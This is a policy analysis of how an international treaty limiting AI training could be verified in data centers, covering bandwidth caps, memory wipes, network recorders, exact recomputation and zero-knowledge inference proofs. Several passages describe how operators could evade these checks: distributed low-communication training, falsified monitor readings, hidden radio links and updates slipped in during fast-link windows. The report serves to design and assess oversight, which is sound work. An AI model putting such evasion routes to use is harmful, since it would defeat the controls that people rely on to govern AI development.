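*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026), from the verification startup Lucid Computing, proposes a design that allows 1,000 times as much traffic, or 125 megabytes a second for each rack. The design adds a router that assigns users' requests to racks at random, so that an operator can't use disguised requests to pass data from one chosen rack to another. Lucid has not yet built the design or had anyone try to defeat it.

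### Experiments on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using a tiny cluster of two servers with two A100 GPUs each, joined by one 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Aaron Scher, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supervised the work.

Training an 8-billion-weight model sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between servers, as did training a smaller model of a different design. Answering questions with a 70-billion-weight model produced about 10 kilobytes of traffic a second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. Video clips took so long to compute that bursts of traffic were far apart.

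They then tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the servers exchange their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still caused spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above anything inference produced.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no measured slowdown. As a rough estimate from their traffic totals, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take nearly four months at that speed instead of about 80 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second, a slowdown of about 2,000 times. DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours, a slowdown of perhaps 20 times. An alarm would easily catch this simple version of DiLoCo, but the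 limit would slow it much less than ordinary training.

Inference may also be harder to confine than the experiment suggested, because the 70-billion-weight model ran on a single server, whereas companies often spread larger models over dozens of GPUs. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an average developer could falsify its readings. They cite a separate 2026 prototype by Amodo, the hardware engineering firm, which limits the bandwidth of each tray of GPUs with a DPU, a processor that handles network traffic. This moves the limit into separate equipment, but inspectors would still need to know that nobody had tampered with it or bypassed it with another cable.

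### Training methods that need little communication

DiLoCo is one of a growing family of methods that reduce communication, and their progress is the main objection to slow links. Developers can let each rack train alone for longer between exchanges, and they can compress what the racks send. If racks stop computing while they exchange data, the slowdown is roughly

1 + S / (c × B × k × t)

where S is the size of a full update, c the compression factor, B the speed of the link, k the number of steps between exchanges, and t the time per step. Scher and Thiergart thought that factors of 100 for both c and k were likely to be possible. The table applies them to a trillion-byte update and ten-second steps.

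| Link speed | Suggested by | Time for one full update | Slowdown of ordinary training | Slowdown if c = k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart | 93 days | 800,000 times | 81 times |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 12 days | 100,000 times | 11 times |
| 10 MB/s | Example above | 28 hours | 10,000 times | 2 times |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours | 800 times | 1.1 times |

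All four links are far too slow for ordinary training, but only the slowest is much of an obstacle to a developer who achieves both factors, by compressing the data and exchanging it less often. It isn't clear that anyone can do both at this scale. Scher and Thiergart took the compression figure from work on fine-tuning, and the evidence for long gaps between exchanges came mostly from models with about a billion weights or fewer.

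More recent results favor the objection. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-weight model from scratch over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to join and leave during the run. The model was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. It is far larger than the models in the earlier experiments, but still about one-fourteenth the size of a trillion-weight model.

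*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) presents another method, which cuts communication by over 95% when several machines share the work on long texts. With models of up to about a billion weights, training over 300-megabit connections progressed as fast as on a system with 100-gigabit links. Three hundred megabits a second is 37.5 megabytes a second, well within Lucid's limit. In November, *SPICE*, by Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), introduced a method in which each machine exchanges only a small part of its weights with a changing set of others. They reported better training with less communication than comparable decentralized methods.

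These results make it risky to base a long-lasting treaty on the assumption that nobody can train a frontier model across thousands of racks with slow links, though none of them shows that it can be done. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for building the means to pause AI development, predicts that fixed sets will offer modest benefits in the near term but quickly become less effective as distributed training improves.

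Lucid's answer is to keep each rack too small to hold the forbidden model. Methods like DiLoCo usually need a full copy of the model, and of the data structures used to train it, at each location that trains independently. For a model with 60 trillion weights, about ten times Lucid's estimate for today's largest, that would take at least 480 terabytes. One rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, so a single copy would fill about 36 racks, and intermediate results for every token would have to cross the slow links between them. Lucid estimates that, with the random router as well, training would need at least 350 times as many GPUs or take at least 350 times as long.

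That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis, not an experiment, and it depends on inspectors controlling which racks sit behind which router. If the operator can choose the arrangement, the penalty could be as low as 25 times, according to the analysis. The analysis also lists runs of about 10 billion weights as the largest public examples of such training, but *Covenant-72B* had already surpassed that size.

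Lucid doesn't claim to stop the training of models that fit in one rack. By its figures, a modern rack training alone would need about 11 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only about 40 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Slow links are therefore much better suited to a ban on new frontier models than to a ban on nearly all training.

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop, because racks that generate attempts at tasks send out only tokens and can receive new weights as small updates. An update that takes 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit-per-second link, as in Gao and colleagues' system, is at most 50 gigabytes and would take up to 83 minutes at 10 megabytes per second. A developer might tolerate that delay, particularly for long tasks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that such limits may not work against reinforcement learning, or against LoRA, a method that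 trains only a small number of weights.

### Wiping the racks' memory

A rack that trains a model alone for days has to store the accumulated changes to that model. Inspectors could require the operator to erase each rack's memory at intervals and reload only approved models. An operator hiding a training run would then have to send the changes out over the slow link before every wipe and bring them back over it afterward. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can send 864 gigabytes in a day, which is less than one uncompressed trillion-byte update. Compression would weaken this barrier too, but changes from a long run are probably harder to compress than those from a few steps.

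The operator must also prove that nothing survived. In the method that Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* (2026) explains, the inspector sends a starting number, and the operator's machine uses it to calculate enough random-looking values to fill the whole memory. Most of these values depend on earlier ones. The inspector then asks for values from randomly chosen places and allows about a millisecond for each reply. If the operator has kept secret data in some of those places, the machine has to recalculate the missing values, and the method is secure as long as

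q < γ

where q is the number of calculation steps the machine can do in the time allowed and γ is the number it needs to recreate a missing value. Amodo measured about 40.9 million steps a second on a server's main processor, which gives 40,900 in a millisecond. It designed the values so that recreating one takes at least 65,536.

In a first demonstration on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the software wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory. Amodo then ran tests on a server with H200 GPUs and scaled up the results. It estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray would take 43 minutes, but that including the tray's 15 terabytes of disk storage would take over 24 hours. Disks slow down when they write continuously. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160 and took more than an hour and a half to fill.

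A daily 43-minute wipe would take up about 3% of a rack's time, plus the time to reload the models, while a daily 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work. An owner could avoid most of this lost time by keeping disks out of the racks. But the operator has to wipe every connected device at the same time, or data could move from a device that hasn't been wiped to one that has. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

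### Costs to legitimate work

The limits would interfere with lawful uses, and the slowest links might already be too slow for ordinary text. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 85 kilobytes a second came from measurements on 2024 equipment. For a fully used modern rack, Lucid calculates about 1.8 megabytes a second of incoming text, or 5 to 6 megabytes with the extra data that network software adds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate about 1.4 megabytes a second for 72 GPUs, which is above the limit they tested.

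Images and video need more bandwidth. Lucid estimates that a rack reading mostly images could need 30 to 60 megabytes per second, so a link of 10 megabytes per second would restrict it severely. An agreement could allow some racks more bandwidth, but a training run could use that bandwidth too. If inspectors kept outgoing traffic low but let video in freely, an operator could still bring in new weights with the video.

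Long documents and conversations are also harder to serve without a back-end network. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and serving systems often move these results between machines. Without the network, the results have to stay in their rack. Under Lucid's design, each new message in a conversation may go to a different rack, which then has to process the whole conversation again.

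Cisco calls the back-end network adapters in a four-GPU server optional for inference but recommends at least 200 gigabits a second per GPU for training. That supports distinguishing the two by their networking needs, though owners of very large models might disagree. DeepSeek would have to redesign the serving system it described in 2025 to fit inside separate racks. AI agents would also need changes, since Lucid would move web searches and code execution out of the racks. Large scientific simulations, fine-tuning and much ordinary research would have to move to other halls, where inspectors would again have to determine what the machines were doing.

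Even loading an approved model is a problem, because it takes as long as sending an update of the same size. Scher and Thiergart calculated that loading Llama 3.1 405B at their proposed speed would take about 75 days. They suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. But at 400 gigabits a second, 20 seconds is enough to slip in a trillion-byte update. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending models through a server that the inspectors trust, which would confirm that each one is approved before it reaches the racks.

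### What inspectors would see, and how long it would last

In a hall altered this way, inspectors could see whether the back-end ports were empty or the adapters removed, and whether every data cable leaving a rack passed through a sealed limiter. Any cable that ran directly from one rack to another would be a violation, whatever data it carried. This rule would be much easier to enforce with cameras than one that depends on what a cable is for.

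Inspectors would still have to test the limiters, since a slow one may look the same as a fast one. They could send a one-gigabyte file through a limiter set to 10 megabytes a second and check that it takes about 100 seconds. They would also need to open servers to look for hidden wireless equipment. Scher and Thiergart note that a connection of 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a group of chips to join a distributed run. They suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals.

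This signature is weak because the owner can restore the old network. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage if large training runs later become safe, but they warn that a change of government could end the arrangement, as when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. If the design uses a switch, the owner can flip it back in seconds. Replacing removed cables takes longer. If each GPU needs one cable and a technician takes five minutes to connect it, a hundred technicians would need about 83 working hours to reconnect a hall of 100,000 GPUs, plus time to find faulty connections.

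Undoing the redesign at Arak would probably have taken years, and Iran would then have had to run the reactor before it had any plutonium. Once reconnected, the hall could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about another month, and the draft treaty's much lower limit within hours. A limit built into the chips, as in the original fixed set, would be harder to reverse, but it would not affect chips companies already have.

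## Checking declared work from records, and the secrets this could expose

If inspectors could leave equipment in a hall to record what its hardware does, they might not need to weaken that hardware. The operator would declare each job, the equipment would keep evidence that the operator could not alter afterward, and inspectors would check some of the declarations against that evidence. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare an operator's accounts with the weight of its uranium cylinders. But a data center's records contain its owner's models, methods and customers' conversations, so checking the records could expose these secrets.

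### Chip logs and cloud bills

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, published an early plan of this kind in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind. Under the plan, every AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in its memory. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint.

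The owner would also keep a transcript of each large training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model at intermediate stages. Inspectors would collect fingerprints of model weights from a random sample of chips and ask the owner to match each one to a transcript. They would then rerun parts of the transcript on computers both sides trusted, to check that the declared training produced those weights.

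This could work with very sparse logs, because a large run occupies many chips for a long time. If 10,000 chips train for 30 days and each saves one fingerprint a day, the run produces 300,000 fingerprints, and inspectors only have to find one that the owner can't explain. Shavit also wanted a register of chip owners, so that nobody could stockpile large numbers of chips that kept no logs. The plan depends on chips that log accurately while their owner has physical control of them, and manufacturers did not design today's chips to do that when the owner and the inspector are rival countries.

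In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues turned instead to records that cloud companies already keep. These companies bill customers for computing, so they know how many chips of which type each customer used and for how long. A visitor can't tell how long chips have run by looking at a rack. Heim and colleagues argued that providers could use such data to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computation a job took, without seeing the customer's code or data.

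That would help a government whose cloud companies are willing to report on their customers. It would help much less if the developer owned the data center, or if the provider's own government wanted to hide the run, because the records would then come from the party under inspection.

### Recorders, fingerprints and an isolated room

A 2026 design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to solve this problem with equipment outside the chips. Its author, Naci Cankaya, presents *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. He assumes that the operator and the inspectors work for rival governments with excellent hackers. The system would work as follows:

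1. A glass splitter on the front-end cable sends a copy of all traffic entering or leaving a group of servers to a recorder, a simple device that nobody can reprogram.
2. The recorder calculates fingerprints of the traffic and signs them digitally. Only the fingerprints go to the inspectors. The operator receives a copy and can confirm that the recorder sent nothing else.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a list of which job each part of it belonged to.
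4. At some later time, the inspectors choose fingerprints at random. The operator brings the matching traffic into an isolated room on its own site.
5. In the room, each side uses its own computers to check the traffic against the fingerprints and run the declared job again. This is recomputation, and it should give the recorded output. The computers also check whether the job was inference and whether it used an approved model.
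6. If the two sides' computers agree, they release a very short result. When everything is in order, it could be just the list of fingerprints they checked.

The operator's list is a declaration, and the fingerprints make it hard to change later, as the electronic mailbox does at an enrichment plant. The operator fails the check outright if it can't produce the traffic for a fingerprint or produces traffic that doesn't match. If the traffic matches but rerunning the job gives a different output, the two sides have to investigate, because the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty.

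Inspectors could learn far more this way than from a power sensor. They could confirm which model produced a particular answer, on which machines and when, and whether someone used the model for a prohibited purpose. Cankaya thinks this much detail is necessary because several plausible rules, such as a ban on using unapproved models, depend little on the total amount of computation.

The design doesn't have to make every violation impossible. It assumes that a government wants to cheat only if it can stay hidden, so it should hold back when

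p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating. A random check has to find only one false entry. But the cost of getting caught may be low if the operator can plausibly blame a malfunction. The working paper says both sides should agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but it does not provide a procedure. It warns against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence, as in the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons.

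Cankaya's design uses splitters and duplicate computers to avoid a problem that arose in nuclear arms control. Researchers in that field spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own computers. The parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters made by fusing glass fibers together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

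Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors, and to be installed within weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the whole system to test whether it can meet these goals. It works only if the recorded cable is the servers' only means of communication.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

Recomputation gives a clear result only if the same job produces the same output twice, and on GPUs it often seems not to. GPUs round the result of each addition, so the order matters. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing. Auditors have therefore had to accept approximate matches, which make it easier for a dishonest operator to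 cheat.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. He ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia GPUs, using two common inference programs without changing them. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as he kept these conditions the same:

- the type of GPU
- the software versions and the number format
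- the number of GPUs sharing the work within each layer
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the GPU processed together

The contents of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results. Batch size is the only factor affecting the results that changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to record just one extra number for each pass through the model. An earlier method that made results independent of batch size slowed inference by about 20%.

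The exception was a small group of routines for models whose weights are compressed into whole numbers. These routines add partial results in the order they arrive, which depends on tiny differences in timing. One 8-billion-weight model gave different results from run to run with such a routine, but identical results with another.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts a GPU's results, including every rounding error. Its predictions matched the results of four types of Nvidia GPU, and he checked it on a complete pass through a 4-billion-weight model. Inspectors may therefore not need the same type of GPU as the operator. A different chip or software version usually produces different rounding errors, so a match is evidence that the operator correctly declared its equipment as well as its model.

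This result removes one of the main technical objections to recomputation, at least for inference on Nvidia hardware. The experiments did not cover training, in which thousands of GPUs must combine their results at every step. Inspectors would also need to rerun jobs from a busy commercial service, with its constant software updates and hardware failures, before they could treat every mismatch as suspicious.

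### Tasks too small for a training run

An exact match shows that the operator ran the program it declared. Someone still has to decide whether that program was training, which could mean examining long and confidential code for methods that nobody outside the company has seen. Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this in 2026. Their rule would require the operator to divide its work into separate tasks, each of which satisfies

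input ≤ a, output ≤ b and computation ≤ c

where a, b and c are limits in the agreement. Every task has to start from the same frozen copy of the approved model and its software. The limits would be high enough for inference but far too low for large training runs.

A training set is far larger than even a very long prompt. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. A training set of a trillion tokens takes up about 2 terabytes, a million times as much, and current training sets are often at least 30 times larger than that. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so training on a trillion tokens would need about three million times as much computation as reading the prompt.

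Dividing the training run into small pieces doesn't remove the problem, because each training step must start from the weights that the previous step produced. Those weights are not in the frozen copy, so they would have to enter the task as input. For Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the weights and the other numbers needed for training take up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the size of the long prompt.

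Like slow links between racks, these limits depend on text being much smaller than weights, but they would apply to recorded tasks rather than cables. They could also protect secrets better than ordinary recomputation. If inspectors only have to confirm each task's size and that rerunning it gives the same result, they may not need to read the code or see the weights, and the task could be rerun on the operator's own computers.

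Reuter and colleagues' proposal is promising but still a design. Negotiators would have to set limits that also allow for video, long documents and AI agents that work for hours, which need larger inputs, larger outputs or more computation than a short conversation. Looser limits would rule out less training, and even strict ones are meant to rule out large training runs, not every small adjustment to a model.

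### Anthropic's FlashProve

With cryptography, an inspector's computer might not need to handle confidential data at all. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. AI customers also have a reason to want such proofs. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider could charge for an expensive model and return answers from a cheaper one.

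In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. With FlashProve, a provider publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights and can then attach a proof to any reply. Anyone can use the proof to check that the model with that fingerprint produced the reply.

Anthropic tested the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes and has to be done only once for roughly 16 million requests. One H100 then produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 17 seconds.

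With FlashProve, proving a reply took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and about 94 times when the inference system was at its busiest. FlashProve would still need only about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens, while the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

At this rate, a provider that serves customers with 1,000 GPUs would need more than 70,000 others to prove every reply. But inspectors could ask for proofs of only a random sample, chosen after the provider had committed to its replies. If they chose 10,000 replies out of a billion, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 26 hours. Inspectors would then have about a 95% chance of catching a provider that had used the wrong model for 0.03% of the replies.

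FlashProve's proofs are less certain than the phrase "cryptographic proof" suggests. Its developers wrote the main security arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system. The software that creates the proofs is not formally verified.

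The proof also shows only which model produced the reply, not what else the GPU did that day, so inspectors would still need another way to account for the rest of the GPU's time. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) accordingly describes such proofs as a possible part of a toolkit for checking limits on the pace of AI development. In Cankaya's design, they could eventually replace the isolated room.

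### How close the tools are to use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the possible checks into six layers, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network recorders, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence of compliance without the others, so an operator trying to hide a large project would have to defeat all six.

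Shavit's logs belong to the layer inside the chips, and Cankaya's design belongs to the layer of network recorders. Recomputation could support several layers, because it checks a declaration against evidence from any of them. The table shows the status of the main methods in early December 2026.

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence | Available now, but dependent on what people know and are willing to reveal |
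| Security features in AI chips | On sale in some leading chips, but not proven secure between rival countries |
| Exact repetition of inference | Working in experiments on Nvidia GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Working prototype, too expensive to use on every reply |
| Power sensors | Working in experiments on one or a few GPUs |
| Network recorders and an isolated room | Designed, but not built as a complete system |
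| Limits on the size of each task | Designed |

Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable until researchers solve many problems, including how to build suitable recorders, small computing clusters that both sides can secure, and enclosures that reveal tampering. The 2026 results made good progress on the mathematics and software. The remaining work involves more hardware, which someone has to manufacture, install and invite experts to attack.

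The Oxford report on verification by Harack and colleagues, also from 2025, gives a fairly optimistic timeline. It concludes that countries could not yet verify rules about data center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Recorders and other devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years to design, produce and install in enough data centers, and no one can inspect the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

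The forecast deliberately assumes difficult conditions: developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. But the five years begin when governments make a serious effort, and a few research groups and one company's prototype probably do not count as one. Harack also expects most AI computation to remain unverifiable if governments lack the political will.

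### Checks that cover only inference

Most of the progress in 2026 was on checking inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only verification, which aims to show that monitored machines only run permitted models. This would suit a treaty that paused training everywhere. Training verification would check that a training run stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui considers this harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

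She mainly disagrees with the order of priorities in proposals such as Plan A, which recommends verifying inference first and training later. She doesn't think inference-only checks are useless, or that researchers should switch to training verification at once.

There are good reasons to check inference before training. Inspectors can rerun the computation behind one customer's answer on a few GPUs, whereas a training run may involve 100,000 GPUs and months of data. Checking a training run also requires the developer to account for its data and methods, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. If a government wanted a pause soon, inference checks would probably be the only technical checks close to ready.

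But the available tools will affect which treaties governments consider. If inspectors can verify only inference, negotiators may have to choose between stopping all training in monitored halls and having no reliable limit on it. Many governments that would accept a cap on large training runs would reject a complete ban, since hospitals, universities and companies also train models. Lui's warning therefore seems right, although it is a reason to start work on training verification earlier rather than to delay the inference tools.

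### Weights, methods and user data

Some of the secrets at risk could leak more easily than others. A model's weights are extremely valuable because anyone who obtains them can run the model without paying to train it. But they are also so large that a faulty monitoring system leaking 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years to leak a trillion weights stored at one byte each.

A limit on data flow that protects the weights very well may do almost nothing to protect the methods. A company may have spent years learning which data to use, how to design a model and which experiments fail, but it could describe an important discovery in a few pages. At the same rate of 1,000 bits a second, a 10-kilobyte document would take 80 seconds to send.

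User data raises a different problem because the users are not parties to the agreement. A random sample of a chatbot's traffic contains users' conversations, including questions about illnesses, legal disputes and unreleased products. If government departments use the same service, their work could be in the sample too.

The designs protect these secrets in different ways. Cankaya's isolated room resembles managed access at a chemical plant. No confidential traffic leaves the site, but the inspectors' computers handle it in the room, so the operator must trust that only the agreed result comes out. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, and according to Constantin, Anthropic says its proofs reveal nothing about the weights. Harack suggests a neutral data center that both countries would build and guard together, where neither could see the data the other submitted for checking.

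Verification could also give too much power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues warn that, without restraint, it could hinder innovation and concentrate information in a few hands. They suggest covering only very large uses of computing, and requiring several parties to approve any action if the monitoring equipment can also shut chips down.

Even perfect cryptography would leave some information exposed. Inspectors who install and check the equipment would learn where the halls are, how many chips they hold, how power reaches them and how they are guarded. A rival could use those facts to plan sabotage or an attack.

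### Access that reassures and exposes

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this danger explains why countries so rarely limit their weapons by agreement. An arms race costs both sides money that a deal would save, but a deal needs monitoring because neither side will trust the other's word. Monitoring that shows a country is complying may also reveal its weaknesses and make it easier to attack.

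In simplified form, an agreement is possible only if

m<sub>assure</sub> ≤ m<sub>safe</sub>

If the least monitoring that would reassure the other country is more than the monitored country can safely accept, no inspection plan will work, even when both governments sincerely want to comply.

One of their main cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. The security services that hid weapons documents from UN inspectors also protected Saddam Hussein, so what inspectors learned about those services could also help someone overthrow him. Saddam's fear of this was reasonable, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services, and American and British forces bombed some of their buildings in December 1998. Iraq kept resisting inspections even after it had destroyed most of its banned weapons, and other governments took the resistance as a sign that it was still hiding them.

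Harack calls the same conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Daley applied the argument to AI in 2026. Daley considers training computation moderately transparent, so some of the reassurance could come from evidence gathered outside the data center. If satellites and power records already show how large a data center is, inspectors need less access to its interior.

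Random checks of fingerprints could reassure a rival with much less access to confidential files, and isolated rooms and zero-knowledge proofs could make a given amount of checking safer to accept. None of these tools removes the conflict between checking and secrecy, because a competitor would still learn from an honest declaration of a large training run when to expect a new model and roughly how much its developer was investing in it.

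### Three inspections or seven

Governments can also fail to agree when their positions are very close. Daley's example is the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Washington proposed seven inspections a year and Moscow three. The seismographs of the time could not always distinguish a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. It had earlier asked for as many as 20 visits a year, while Moscow regarded inspections largely as an excuse for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they continued underground tests for decades.

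With recorders in place, the number of checks might be easier to negotiate. In 1963, each additional inspection meant another group of foreigners traveling through Soviet territory. Raising the number of random checks in a data center from 3,000 to 7,000 a day would require more computing in the isolated room, but no more visitors. Experts could also calculate how likely a proposed number of checks was to expose a violation of a given size.

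The equipment itself could be harder to accept. Cankaya's design requires continuous monitoring of who enters each data center, regular inspections of the optical parts, and confidence that nobody has added another cable. A government that refuses seven short visits a year is unlikely to agree to this. Even the American inspectors stationed long-term at a Russian missile factory were limited to the outside of the plant.

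Harack recommends that governments keep AI facilities away from advanced military equipment and other sensitive sites, so that future inspections would expose fewer secrets. This would be much easier while companies are still choosing where to build than after a treaty has given inspectors the right to enter.
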